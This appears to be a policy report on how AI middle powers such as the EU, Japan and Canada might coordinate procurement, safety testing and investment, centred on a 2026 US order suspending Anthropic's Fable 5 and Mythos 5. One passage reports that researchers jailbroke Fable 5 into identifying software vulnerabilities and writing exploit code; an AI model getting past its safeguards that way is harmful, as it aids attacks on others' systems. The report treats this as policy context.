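# Can middle powers act together on AI? Shared procurement standards, joint safety testing and pooled investment

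## Which countries count as middle powers, and what each has to offer

A middle power is, loosely, a state that can influence world politics but cannot set its terms alone. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), the term is used more narrowly for advanced economies other than the United States and China, whose firms build most of the leading models. The usual examples are the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada. All six depend heavily on American companies for models, chips and cloud services (computing power rented over the internet). During 2026 a debate developed over whether they could reduce that dependence by acting together.

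### What makes a middle power

Scholars of international relations have not agreed on a definition of a middle power, according to the literature review in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Some rank states by military and material strength or by influence in their region. Others look at how a state behaves in multilateral institutions, or at whether its own diplomats use the label.

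Writers on AI policy use the term "middle power" more practically. *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, a 2025 essay by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, uses it for "most advanced economies that are not the US or China", with examples including Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) bases its definition on capacity instead of wealth. There, a middle power has strong institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

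Schwab and colleagues object that a test based on economic advancement leaves out countries whose rules matter, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers. They instead count a jurisdiction as a middle power if no frontier developer has its headquarters there but its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. They take their threshold for "frontier" from SB 53, a Californian law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models. Estimates of the computing power used to train those models still put both companies below the threshold on 30 July 2026.

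The UK is hard to classify for another reason. DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, grew up in London, but Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million, and its models now belong to an American company. A workable definition therefore has to depend on ownership and legal control. A middle power is an economy with real weight in AI markets or supply chains but no domestically owned and controlled developer of the most capable models. The definition includes supply chains because Taiwan, with its small market and little regulatory reach, would otherwise be excluded.

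Each of these economies, as Schwab and colleagues put it, has to govern models made by "companies it cannot license or tax". The response is usually called sovereign AI, a country's effort to control some of the AI systems, data or computing power it relies on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* divides it into control over infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. For governments that want more of this control, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. Buying, testing and investing together are all ways of sharing sovereignty.

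Self-sufficiency in AI is not a realistic option for middle powers, because the necessary parts are spread across too many countries. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, and Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) both dismiss it for this reason.

### Who holds what in the AI stack

The industry calls those parts together the AI stack. Minerals and energy are at the bottom, followed by chips, data centres, models and, at the top, the applications that people and firms use.

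Canada is strongest in the physical inputs to AI. It has large mineral reserves, and its cool climate, clean power and fairly cheap electricity lower the cost of running a data centre. France is expanding its energy production and building what should be Europe's largest AI campus with Nvidia, the American chip designer, and an Abu Dhabi state investor. Japan is mostly trying to get more out of its existing infrastructure. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States, and thinks it may give middle powers more leverage than any other input. The claim about leverage seems optimistic, because the Gulf states also sell cheap energy and a company that dislikes one country's conditions can build in another. Spare power is therefore more useful for attracting investment than for winning concessions.

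The American AI chip industry depends on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Nvidia's processors account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, but Nvidia does not make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands to print circuits onto silicon. South Korea has a leading position in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI processor supplied with data. Japan supplies materials, wafers and production equipment. The six lack a processor of their own that large buyers would take in place of Nvidia's or Google's.

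Analysts disagree about how much bargaining power these chokepoints provide. Liu regards ASML's machines as a potential weapon, since withholding them would cut a country off from advanced AI chips. Leicht would rather trade such bottlenecks for guaranteed access to American models and computing power. Brookings warns against using them as pressure at all, because a threat would invite the confrontation that a coalition of middle powers ought to avoid. US export rules already reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the owners of these chokepoints are not entirely free to decide how to use them. Using a chokepoint can also lead the target to develop its own supply. Liu recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Seoul responded by fostering its own producers. The episode is also awkward because both countries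 would be core members of almost any AI coalition.

The six are much weaker in data centres. The United States has 5,427, while Germany and the UK have around 525 each, according to Quartz. China has only 449, which suggests that the number of data centres is a poor guide to capacity. Stanford HAI reports that the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. But most countries still rely almost entirely on American cloud providers, and publicly backed projects buy American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, plans to train models for robots on about 27,500 Nvidia processors. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the C$13 billion Meta has committed to a single data centre in Alberta with the C$2 billion the federal government has committed to computing power.

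South Korea does best of the six in AI models. Using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France and the UK with one each. Epoch AI keeps adding past releases, and South Korea's science ministry has since put the 2025 totals at 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. But "notable" is a loose category, and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, still makes models but now also hosts other companies' models and sells computing capacity. It relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers.

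Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, ease the shortage. Chatham House considers them much better for a middle power than proprietary foreign models, but still a form of dependence. Many of the cheap and capable ones are Chinese.

The six have more to offer in applications, especially industrial ones. Japanese, South Korean and German factories generate operating data that outsiders cannot easily reproduce, and Japan and South Korea are strong in robotics. Brookings sees the best opening here but cautions that China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. It therefore recommends concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the machines and will pay more for a supplier they trust.

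Europe's particular asset is its customers. According to Brookings, access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Leicht agrees that it did so in the past but thinks this influence has recently started to fail.

Research talent matters at every layer, but middle powers have tended to train researchers for other countries' companies. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal did much of the work behind modern AI. American firms then bought the Canadian ventures, hired the researchers and earned most of the money, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UK lost DeepMind in a similar way.

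| Economy | Main assets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Lithography and optics; large market; industrial customers; Mistral | AI processors; cloud providers of scale; agreement among members on who hosts and who pays |
| UK | Research talent; a public institute that tests advanced models | A British-owned frontier laboratory; computing power under its own control |
| Japan | Chip materials and equipment; robotics; factory data | AI processors; private AI investment |
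| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory; competitive models; electronics and heavy industry | AI processors; private AI investment |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of almost all leading AI chips | Leading models; formal diplomatic standing |
| Canada | Energy and minerals; research talent; large pension funds; Cohere | Firms that turn research into products; computing power under its own control |

### The size of the gap

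According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, $5.9 billion in the UK, $4.4 billion in France, $4.3 billion in Canada, $3.9 billion in Germany, $1.8 billion in South Korea and $1.1 billion in Japan. Europe as a whole, Canada, South Korea and Japan add up to about $28 billion, a tenth of the American total. These figures cover private financing such as venture capital. They leave out what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres, as well as state funds, which makes China's investment look smaller than it is.

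*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, as of 30 October. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and gives a total of up to $828 billion. Some of the money is for things other than AI, and some is for buildings outside the United States. The pace may not last. In the third quarter, four of the five companies spent more than their operations brought in, and the scale of the spending helped to set off a sharp fall in share prices. Even so, a coalition of middle powers could not match half of this spending.

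Ownership of computing power is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate does not show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that American companies often build abroad and that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the chips they use. Ownership is still probably the right measure of dependence, because a data centre near Frankfurt that belongs to an American company remains within reach of American law.

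### Carney's speech and the call to act together

The debate's slogan comes from *Davos 2026*, the address that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), gave to the World Economic Forum on 20 January. In its only sentence on AI, Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hegemons are dominant states, and hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres. The American hyperscalers are the same five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

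Carney's argument was general, but it fits AI closely. A middle power that bargains alone with a great power does so from weakness, and several bargaining separately end up competing to be the most accommodating. Countries that share the cost of protecting themselves against pressure pay less than countries that each build their own defences. Carney recommended "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems, rather than one grand alliance. He pointed to the buyers' clubs for critical minerals that Canada was helping to form around the G7 group of rich democracies.

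Leicht had been writing about AI middle powers the year before Carney's speech, but now the leader of a close American ally had said in public that integration with a great power could become a source of subordination. Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* that the speech won wide praise and displeased President Trump. The Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) quickly treated the line about hyperscalers as a test of whether the country could run its digital systems beyond Washington's reach. The worry became much more concrete in June, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user.

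Leicht and Ball, writing within a month of Carney's speech, reached a different conclusion. They argued that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. On that view, duplicating American infrastructure takes money away from putting AI to use.

Those who favour joint action mostly propose some mix of buying, testing and investing together. Under a shared procurement standard, several governments write the same requirement into their AI purchases, so a supplier that refuses it risks losing all of them as customers. In joint safety testing, public institutes examine advanced models together and, ideally, accept one another's results. Joint investment pools money for projects too large for one country, such as computing centres or a frontier model.

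## What it means for a supplier state to dictate terms

Advocates of buying, testing and investing together want protection from supplier states. A supplier state is a government with legal authority over firms that supply AI models, chips or cloud services to other countries. In this debate, it usually means the United States. Advocates fear dictation, meaning that the US government will use other countries' dependence to set terms they would otherwise refuse. People often use "dictation" to describe milder problems, which have different remedies.

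A country that imports a product does not depend on any one supplier if many sellers in many places offer it. Relying on one firm is riskier, because the firm may raise its prices, drop the product or fail, but a second supplier removes most of that risk. A ministry that runs its systems on Microsoft's cloud and keeps Google's in reserve has this protection, though it is still exposed to the US government, which has authority over both companies. Such exposure becomes coercion only when the government demands something and threatens to cut off supply to get it. Competition law and a spare contract are enough to protect a buyer from a domineering firm, but resisting a government requires a supplier outside its jurisdiction, systems the buyer can run itself, or something to withhold in return.

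### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a work of political science, gives the standard account of how governments turn this exposure into power. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and many services become more useful as more people join them, so over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Banks around the world, for instance, send each other payment instructions through one messaging service, SWIFT. Companies build hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over a hub gains leverage that nobody intended to give it. Users find it hard to leave because a rival hub is worth joining only if many others move at the same time, which gives buyers a reason to coordinate.

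A government can exploit a network hub in two ways. It can deny others access or penalise them for using the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Or it can collect information from whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. Either use requires jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies able to exploit it. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies met these requirements and could use the hub in both ways. Farrell and Newman concluded that on the internet, the United States could gather information but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

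Cloud computing fits this theory well, since customers build their systems around one provider's services and moving them is slow and expensive. Frontier models fit it less well and are closer to a scarce good with a handful of sellers. A few companies dominate because the models cost so much to build, and a user can switch from one to another without waiting for others to do the same. But the leading sellers are all American, so switching between them does not take a buyer out of the US government's reach.

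The panopticon effect can operate without a cut-off, and users may not notice it. Whatever a user types into a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Keeping the data for this safety purpose is not evidence of spying, but American courts and agencies can order American companies to hand data over. For a foreign ministry or a hospital, that may be a more persistent worry than losing access.

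### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The chokepoint effect reached AI models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

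At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported that it ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence (News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a product or service to foreign countries or persons. It took effect immediately and also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

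The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards). It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including its own older models and a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it said researchers from the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

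Allied governments learned of the order at the same time as everyone else. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", and Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said the UK could not carry on this way and remain sovereign. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports both remarks, as well as President Macron's complaint at the G7 summit that the American reaction was in some regards "strictly nationalist". The European Commission asked for a solution that did not discriminate against partners. Carney, who had been arguing for diversification since January, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence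 Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

Britain sought an exemption from the ban on its own. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied the White House, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. At the G7, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, but few details emerged.

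The US lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all American. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counted 18 days from removal to release. Foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos 5. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing it only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

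Anthropic made concessions to reach this outcome. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the US government expanded early access to models that matter for national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, its threat reports ahead of publication, and computing power for government research. Much of this extended work already under way. An executive order of 2 June had called on American developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, according to the French AI and Digital Council (2026). For other countries, this is a mild form of the panopticon effect, because the US government learns first what a new model can do, including which flaws it can find in everyone's software. By September, Britain's place in the order of access was in dispute.

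The order's legality is unsettled. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several weaknesses. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered all foreign nationals. A person who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released its technology to that person. Commerce had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One company sued on 23 June on similar grounds.

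Farrell and Newman's second condition is that a state has the domestic institutions to cut others off. In 2019 they thought the United States lacked those institutions for the internet. In 2026 the US government improvised a way to cut off access to AI models with a single letter. A court could strike that down, although Congress could then pass a sounder law to replace it.

### Was it dictation?

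Lutnick's order probably did not dictate terms, if that means setting terms for other countries. It required nothing of France, Canada or Japan, and no concession from any of them would have ended it. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that the administration acted for domestic reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. On this account, allies were "mere collateral damage", and those who tried to negotiate had wrongly assumed that the order must be about them because it hurt them so much.

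The way the order came about supports this reading. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. A government planning to pressure its allies would normally consult its diplomats first. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The order's terms also fit this reading, since they shut out American customers along with everyone else.

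National preference did shape how the episode ended, even if it did not start it. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. But favouring one's own organisations is not the same as making demands of other governments.

The collateral-damage reading should worry middle powers more than the alternative, and it changes what they should do. A coalition of buyers can deter a government that is considering whether to pressure them by ensuring that the pressure would hurt that government too, but it cannot deter a government that has not thought about them. The useful protections against accidents of American politics are a backup system that already works, contracts that provide for an interruption, and officials in Washington whose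 job includes asking how a decision will affect allies. Bargaining power helps mainly with the last of these. Much writing on joint action treats bargaining power and insurance against disruption as the same thing, but the events of June 2026 called for insurance.

The episode made later threats to withdraw a model more believable, so an American negotiator would now hardly need to state one. Before June, a foreign government could doubt that the United States would, or legally could, withdraw a commercial model overnight.

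### Chip export rules

Washington has restricted chips for longer than models, and the evidence of deliberate pressure is stronger for chips. In the best-known case, the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 processor, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, to China and other countries under American arms restrictions. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy and began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The target was China, a rival, but the same method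 would work on any customer, because it requires only a notice to one company and takes effect immediately.

Foreign direct product rules let the United States restrict exports of chips made abroad with American software or equipment, even if the chips never pass through the United States. In 2020 the US Commerce Department applied such a rule to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and Taiwan's TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers. In December 2024 the department extended the approach to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had already introduced their own export controls after long American lobbying, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

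The United States came close to dictating terms to two allies, the Netherlands and Japan. It could regulate Dutch and Japanese companies directly, and it exempted countries whose governments imposed similar rules. Both allies had their own security concerns about China, so it is hard to know how much they would have refused without American pressure.

A clearer case of dictation almost followed in early March 2026, when Commerce officials drafted a rule that would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Under the draft, a country whose companies wanted 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Even orders of up to 100,000 would have needed assurances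 from one government to another. The previous administration had also rationed chips by country, but it let close allies buy without limit. Commerce withdrew the new draft on 13 March, and an official described the discussions as preliminary. Had the rule taken effect, even allies might have had to meet American conditions, such as investing in American data centres, to get chips for their own.

### The argument for joint action

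The case for middle powers acting together has five premises, which its advocates seldom set out separately:

1. Middle powers depend deeply on AI supplied by companies under one foreign government.
2. That government may exploit the dependence.
3. No middle power can fix this alone.
4. Several of them together can.
5. The result is worth what it costs.

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false, and a government can accept the first two but reject the rest. For example, it might decide that the danger is real but that a good bilateral relationship with Washington would be an easier way to protect itself.

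The first premise is sound for chips and cloud services, because American companies design and own so much of the world's AI hardware, but it is less certain for models. The June suspension removed a product that had been on sale for three days, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on OpenAI's. The 18-day suspension was alarming, but it was a poor test of how much a country would suffer from losing American AI altogether. The damage was most serious in cybersecurity. Anthropic had given about 200 institutions in 15 countries an earlier preview of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, and the order kept foreign defenders from its successor, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. A defender with an older model is at a disadvantage if an attacker has a better one. If other kinds of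 work come to depend on the newest model in the same way, the first premise will hold for models too.

The second premise, in the modest form given here, is more likely than not to be true. The United States has shown that it can cut off a model in an evening, and it has used its reach over foreign chipmakers to bring allied policy closer to its own. The administration has also been willing to link unrelated issues. According to Al Jazeera, Trump threatened to stop supplying weapons to Ukraine unless European allies helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. There is, however, no case of Washington withholding AI from an ally to extract a concession. The March draft would have been one, but officials dropped it within days of its becoming public. The premise therefore rests on US capability, related cases and a judgement about this administration's character. That is enough to justify some spending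 on precautions, but perhaps not hundreds of billions.

The other three premises depend on the evidence below, from attempts to buy, test and invest together in AI and from earlier joint programmes in other industries. Britain's failed request for an exemption gives the third some early support. It supports the fourth less, because the other G7 leaders had no evident success either. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in the letter that reopened Mythos 5 to its first users, cited Anthropic's cooperation and the government's assessment of the risk that the model would fall into the wrong hands.

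### Sales, chokepoints and Chinese models

Sceptics of the second premise rightly point out that American AI companies need foreign customers. *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (Axios, 2026) observed during the suspension that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations assume the whole world will adopt their best models. The administration's policy is also to export the full American AI stack, and Brookings argued that the embargo undermined that policy by treating allies as adversaries. Since the US government wants to sell American AI abroad and companies are lobbying it to do so, it should be reluctant to frighten foreign buyers.

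It was not reluctant enough in June. Commercial interests seem to shorten restrictions more than prevent them, and they protect some products better than others. Leicht considers Nvidia far more influential with this administration than Anthropic, and even Nvidia lost billions of dollars before the policy on China loosened. Companies also have little reason to resist some conditions. A rule that made foreign governments pay for data centres in the United States would cost an American chip designer little if its chips still sold.

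Another reply is that middle powers hold their own chokepoints in ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips and TSMC's factories. China has shown that a country can use such chokepoints against the United States. Farrell, who developed the original theory with Newman, wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy* that Washington was learning what it is like to have others use its own methods against it.

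Middle powers have less leverage than the comparison with China suggests. China's government controls its own exports and does not rely on American troops. Three governments with different fears control the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese chokepoints, and South Korea and Taiwan look to the United States for their defence. Japan, South Korea and the UK have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure this same supply chain. An embargo on lithography machines would also act slowly, leaving existing chip factories and data centres running for a long time, whereas Anthropic's models became unavailable within hours. Stopping memory exports would do damage sooner, because every new AI processor needs memory, but it would also hurt the Korean companies that sell it. The United States could retaliate quickly through the chip rules, tariffs or its military commitments.

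Leicht sees one situation in which the threat might be credible. If a coalition were building its own frontier model and Washington tried to block the necessary chips, members could respond by restricting lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asia joined, memory. They would demand only that chip sales continue. Nvidia depends on those inputs, so it would have a strong reason to take the coalition's side in Washington. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and admits that it is very risky, since it would use up most of the members' leverage. The logic is sound in that a threat to stop supplying someone who has stopped supplying you is easier to believe than a threat made to win something new, but it works only if all the holders of chokepoints stand firm at the same time.

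The last objection is that Chinese open-weight models already provide a fallback, since nobody can switch off a model that a user has downloaded. Leicht told Axios that for some purposes they would make "an attractive back-up" at relatively little risk. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, estimated in January 2026 that China was about six months behind at the frontier. In Anthropic's own tests in June, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report and produced the same demonstration of an attack. But those tasks were easy, and much weaker American models also managed them, so the result is weak evidence of how Kimi would perform on the harder work for which defenders wanted Mythos.

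A lag of several months is tolerable for hospital paperwork but much less so for cyber defence, where the attacker may be using the newer model. The lag may also grow. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that Chinese laboratories almost certainly narrowed the gap partly through distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. If the United States keeps its best models away from foreigners, Chinese laboratories will have fewer good answers to copy, and the fallback will weaken when middle powers need it most.

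Open weights remove only part of the dependence. A downloaded model still has to run on chips, most of them Nvidia's. It also becomes outdated quickly, and a Chinese company decides whether to release a replacement. The Chinese government could stop these releases or allow them only on conditions. A country that built its public services around these models would keep the versions it had already downloaded but rely on Beijing for new ones.

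## Shared procurement standards: what governments could agree to demand

Governments buy services from the companies they depend on, so their contracts can provide some of the protection they lacked in June 2026. An agency can require, for example, a warning before a service ends or the means to move its data to another company. People who want governments to do this together often call it "joint procurement", a phrase that covers at least five arrangements.

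### Five kinds of joint procurement

The least demanding arrangement is a shared procurement standard in the strict sense, meaning a set of common contract requirements. Each government still runs its own tenders and chooses its own suppliers, so it gives up little more than some freedom in drafting contracts. Common clauses can change what existing suppliers offer, but they do not create new suppliers.

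Shared standards lose much of their benefit if every government checks compliance for itself. Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's finding that a supplier complies, which means trusting foreign auditors and the officials who supervise them. Small suppliers gain most from this. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), cloud companies must obtain several certificates to sell across Europe because security schemes differ between countries. Amazon can spread that cost over far more sales than the French provider OVHcloud, which earns 48% of its revenue in France.

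Reciprocal access lets each member's suppliers bid for the other members' public contracts. It is politically harder than sharing a clause, because a government must expose its national champions to foreign competition. Canada already has such an arrangement in defence. It was the first country outside the EU to join the SAFE programme, which lets its firms bid for EU defence contracts, according to *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest commentary published by RUSI, the British defence research institute. Reciprocal access gives Canadian or South Korean companies a bigger market but puts no direct pressure on American ones.

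In joint purchasing, several governments buy through one negotiation or one contract, as EU members did for COVID-19 vaccines. They have to agree on what they need and when, and let a single negotiator choose the supplier. A supplier can win or lose all of their business at once.

A binding purchase pledge is the most demanding commitment. Governments promise to spend a set share of their budget for some category on qualifying products, even if a better or cheaper product appears elsewhere. A young company can then borrow against the promised revenue before it has built anything.

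A coalition can combine these arrangements, but advocates sometimes credit one with the effects of another. Microsoft may offer better terms if governments adopt common clauses, but building an alternative supplier requires commitments to buy from it.

### The terms a shared standard could contain

Which terms are worth demanding depends on whether the buyer fears the company or the company's government.

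Portability terms let a customer take its data and workloads (the programs it runs on a provider's computers) elsewhere, which limits a supplier's power to raise prices. After the American firm Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many organisations use to run their servers, users reported price rises of 800% to 1,500%, according to the European Commission. An EU law, the Data Act, already gives cloud customers a right to switch, and a study for the European Parliament (2025) recommended requiring open standards and more than one supplier in public IT contracts. Switching is harder with closed AI models. An agency that has adapted one to its own work cannot take the result with it, because the weights belong to the developer. But it can insist on keeping its instructions, training examples and test results, which make it easier to adapt another model.

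A notice clause obliges a supplier to warn customers before it withdraws or changes a service, and a continuity clause obliges it to keep the old version running for a time. Both protect customers when a company wants to retire a product. Neither would have helped much on 12 June, because no contract could oblige Anthropic to disobey an order that took effect at once. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court also lost services after the United States imposed sanctions. To keep working when a government cuts off a service, a customer needs to have a second supplier already under contract, keep a current copy of its data outside the first supplier's systems and occasionally rehearse the switch.

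A right to run the model locally gives the buyer a copy to use on its own machines or those of a company it trusts. The copy would keep working through an order like June's, but without updates. Developers of closed models have strong reasons to refuse, because the weights are among their most valuable assets and every copy gives thieves another target. One compromise is escrow, in which a third party holds the copy and releases it only if the service stops. That protects the buyer if the developer goes bankrupt, but an American order could also forbid the release, unless the copy is already abroad with someone beyond US jurisdiction. For now, governments can realistically expect the right to run a model locally mainly from developers of open-weight models, who grant it to everyone.

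Governments could also require independent test results and incident reporting. With independent test results, an agency does not have to rely on the developer's own account of how capable or safe a model is. Incident reporting requires the supplier to tell customers, within a fixed time, about breaches, serious failures and newly found ways to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic promised the US government quick notice of serious jailbreaks as part of getting Fable 5 back on sale. Other governments that buy the same models could demand the same notice on the same day. This would add little work for a developer, which has to write the report anyway, and it would reduce the US government's head start in learning what a new model can do.

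Only terms about legal jurisdiction deal directly with a foreign government's power. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities with a valid warrant can make a provider hand over data wherever it is stored. According to the European Commission, a Microsoft representative testifying under oath to the French Senate could not guarantee that French data would never reach the US authorities. To reduce this risk, France requires sensitive government data to be hosted on services certified under SecNumCloud. European companies offer these services either alone or in joint ventures with American companies. A joint venture gives Europeans control of the operation, but the American partner may still be able to stop supplying software updates.

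A jurisdiction clause also has to cover every layer of the service. *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty* (2026), by the European digital-policy group Open Future, points out that an agency can switch to European software and remain dependent if that software runs on a hyperscaler's cloud. The paper suggests using software purchases to steer demand towards cloud providers that meet set criteria.

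A company can fairly easily grant terms that restrain its own conduct, but terms that restrain its government are hard for it to grant. A coalition that obtained only portability, test evidence and incident reports would get better service from American suppliers but would be hardly any safer from an order by the US government.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The most detailed text is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law published on 3 June, nine days before the order against Fable 5. It would give each cloud service one of four "Union assurance levels", based on how well it is protected from foreign interference. Level 3 includes tests of ownership, control and staff, while level 4 requires control of the whole supply chain with no interference from outside the EU, according to Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development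 Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

A company would apply to the authority in its home member state for a rating. Authorities in other member states could object, and the Commission would settle disputes. Recognised services would go on a public register from which agencies anywhere in the EU could buy. The Act thus combines common requirements with mutual recognition. A wider coalition would also need a procedure for cases in which one country distrusts another's judgement, but it has no equivalent of the Commission to run it.

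Within a year of the law taking effect, each member state would have to identify which public services matter for public order and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. It would weigh the sensitivity of the data, the risk of foreign access and the harm from an interruption. Other public bodies would need only level 1. If an assessment required an agency to change services, the agency would have up to 12 months to do so.

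Agencies could claim an exemption if no recognised service could do the job, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. These exemptions are reasonable for an individual hospital or ministry, but together they would apply most broadly to the services where Europe is most dependent, because it has no good substitute for them.

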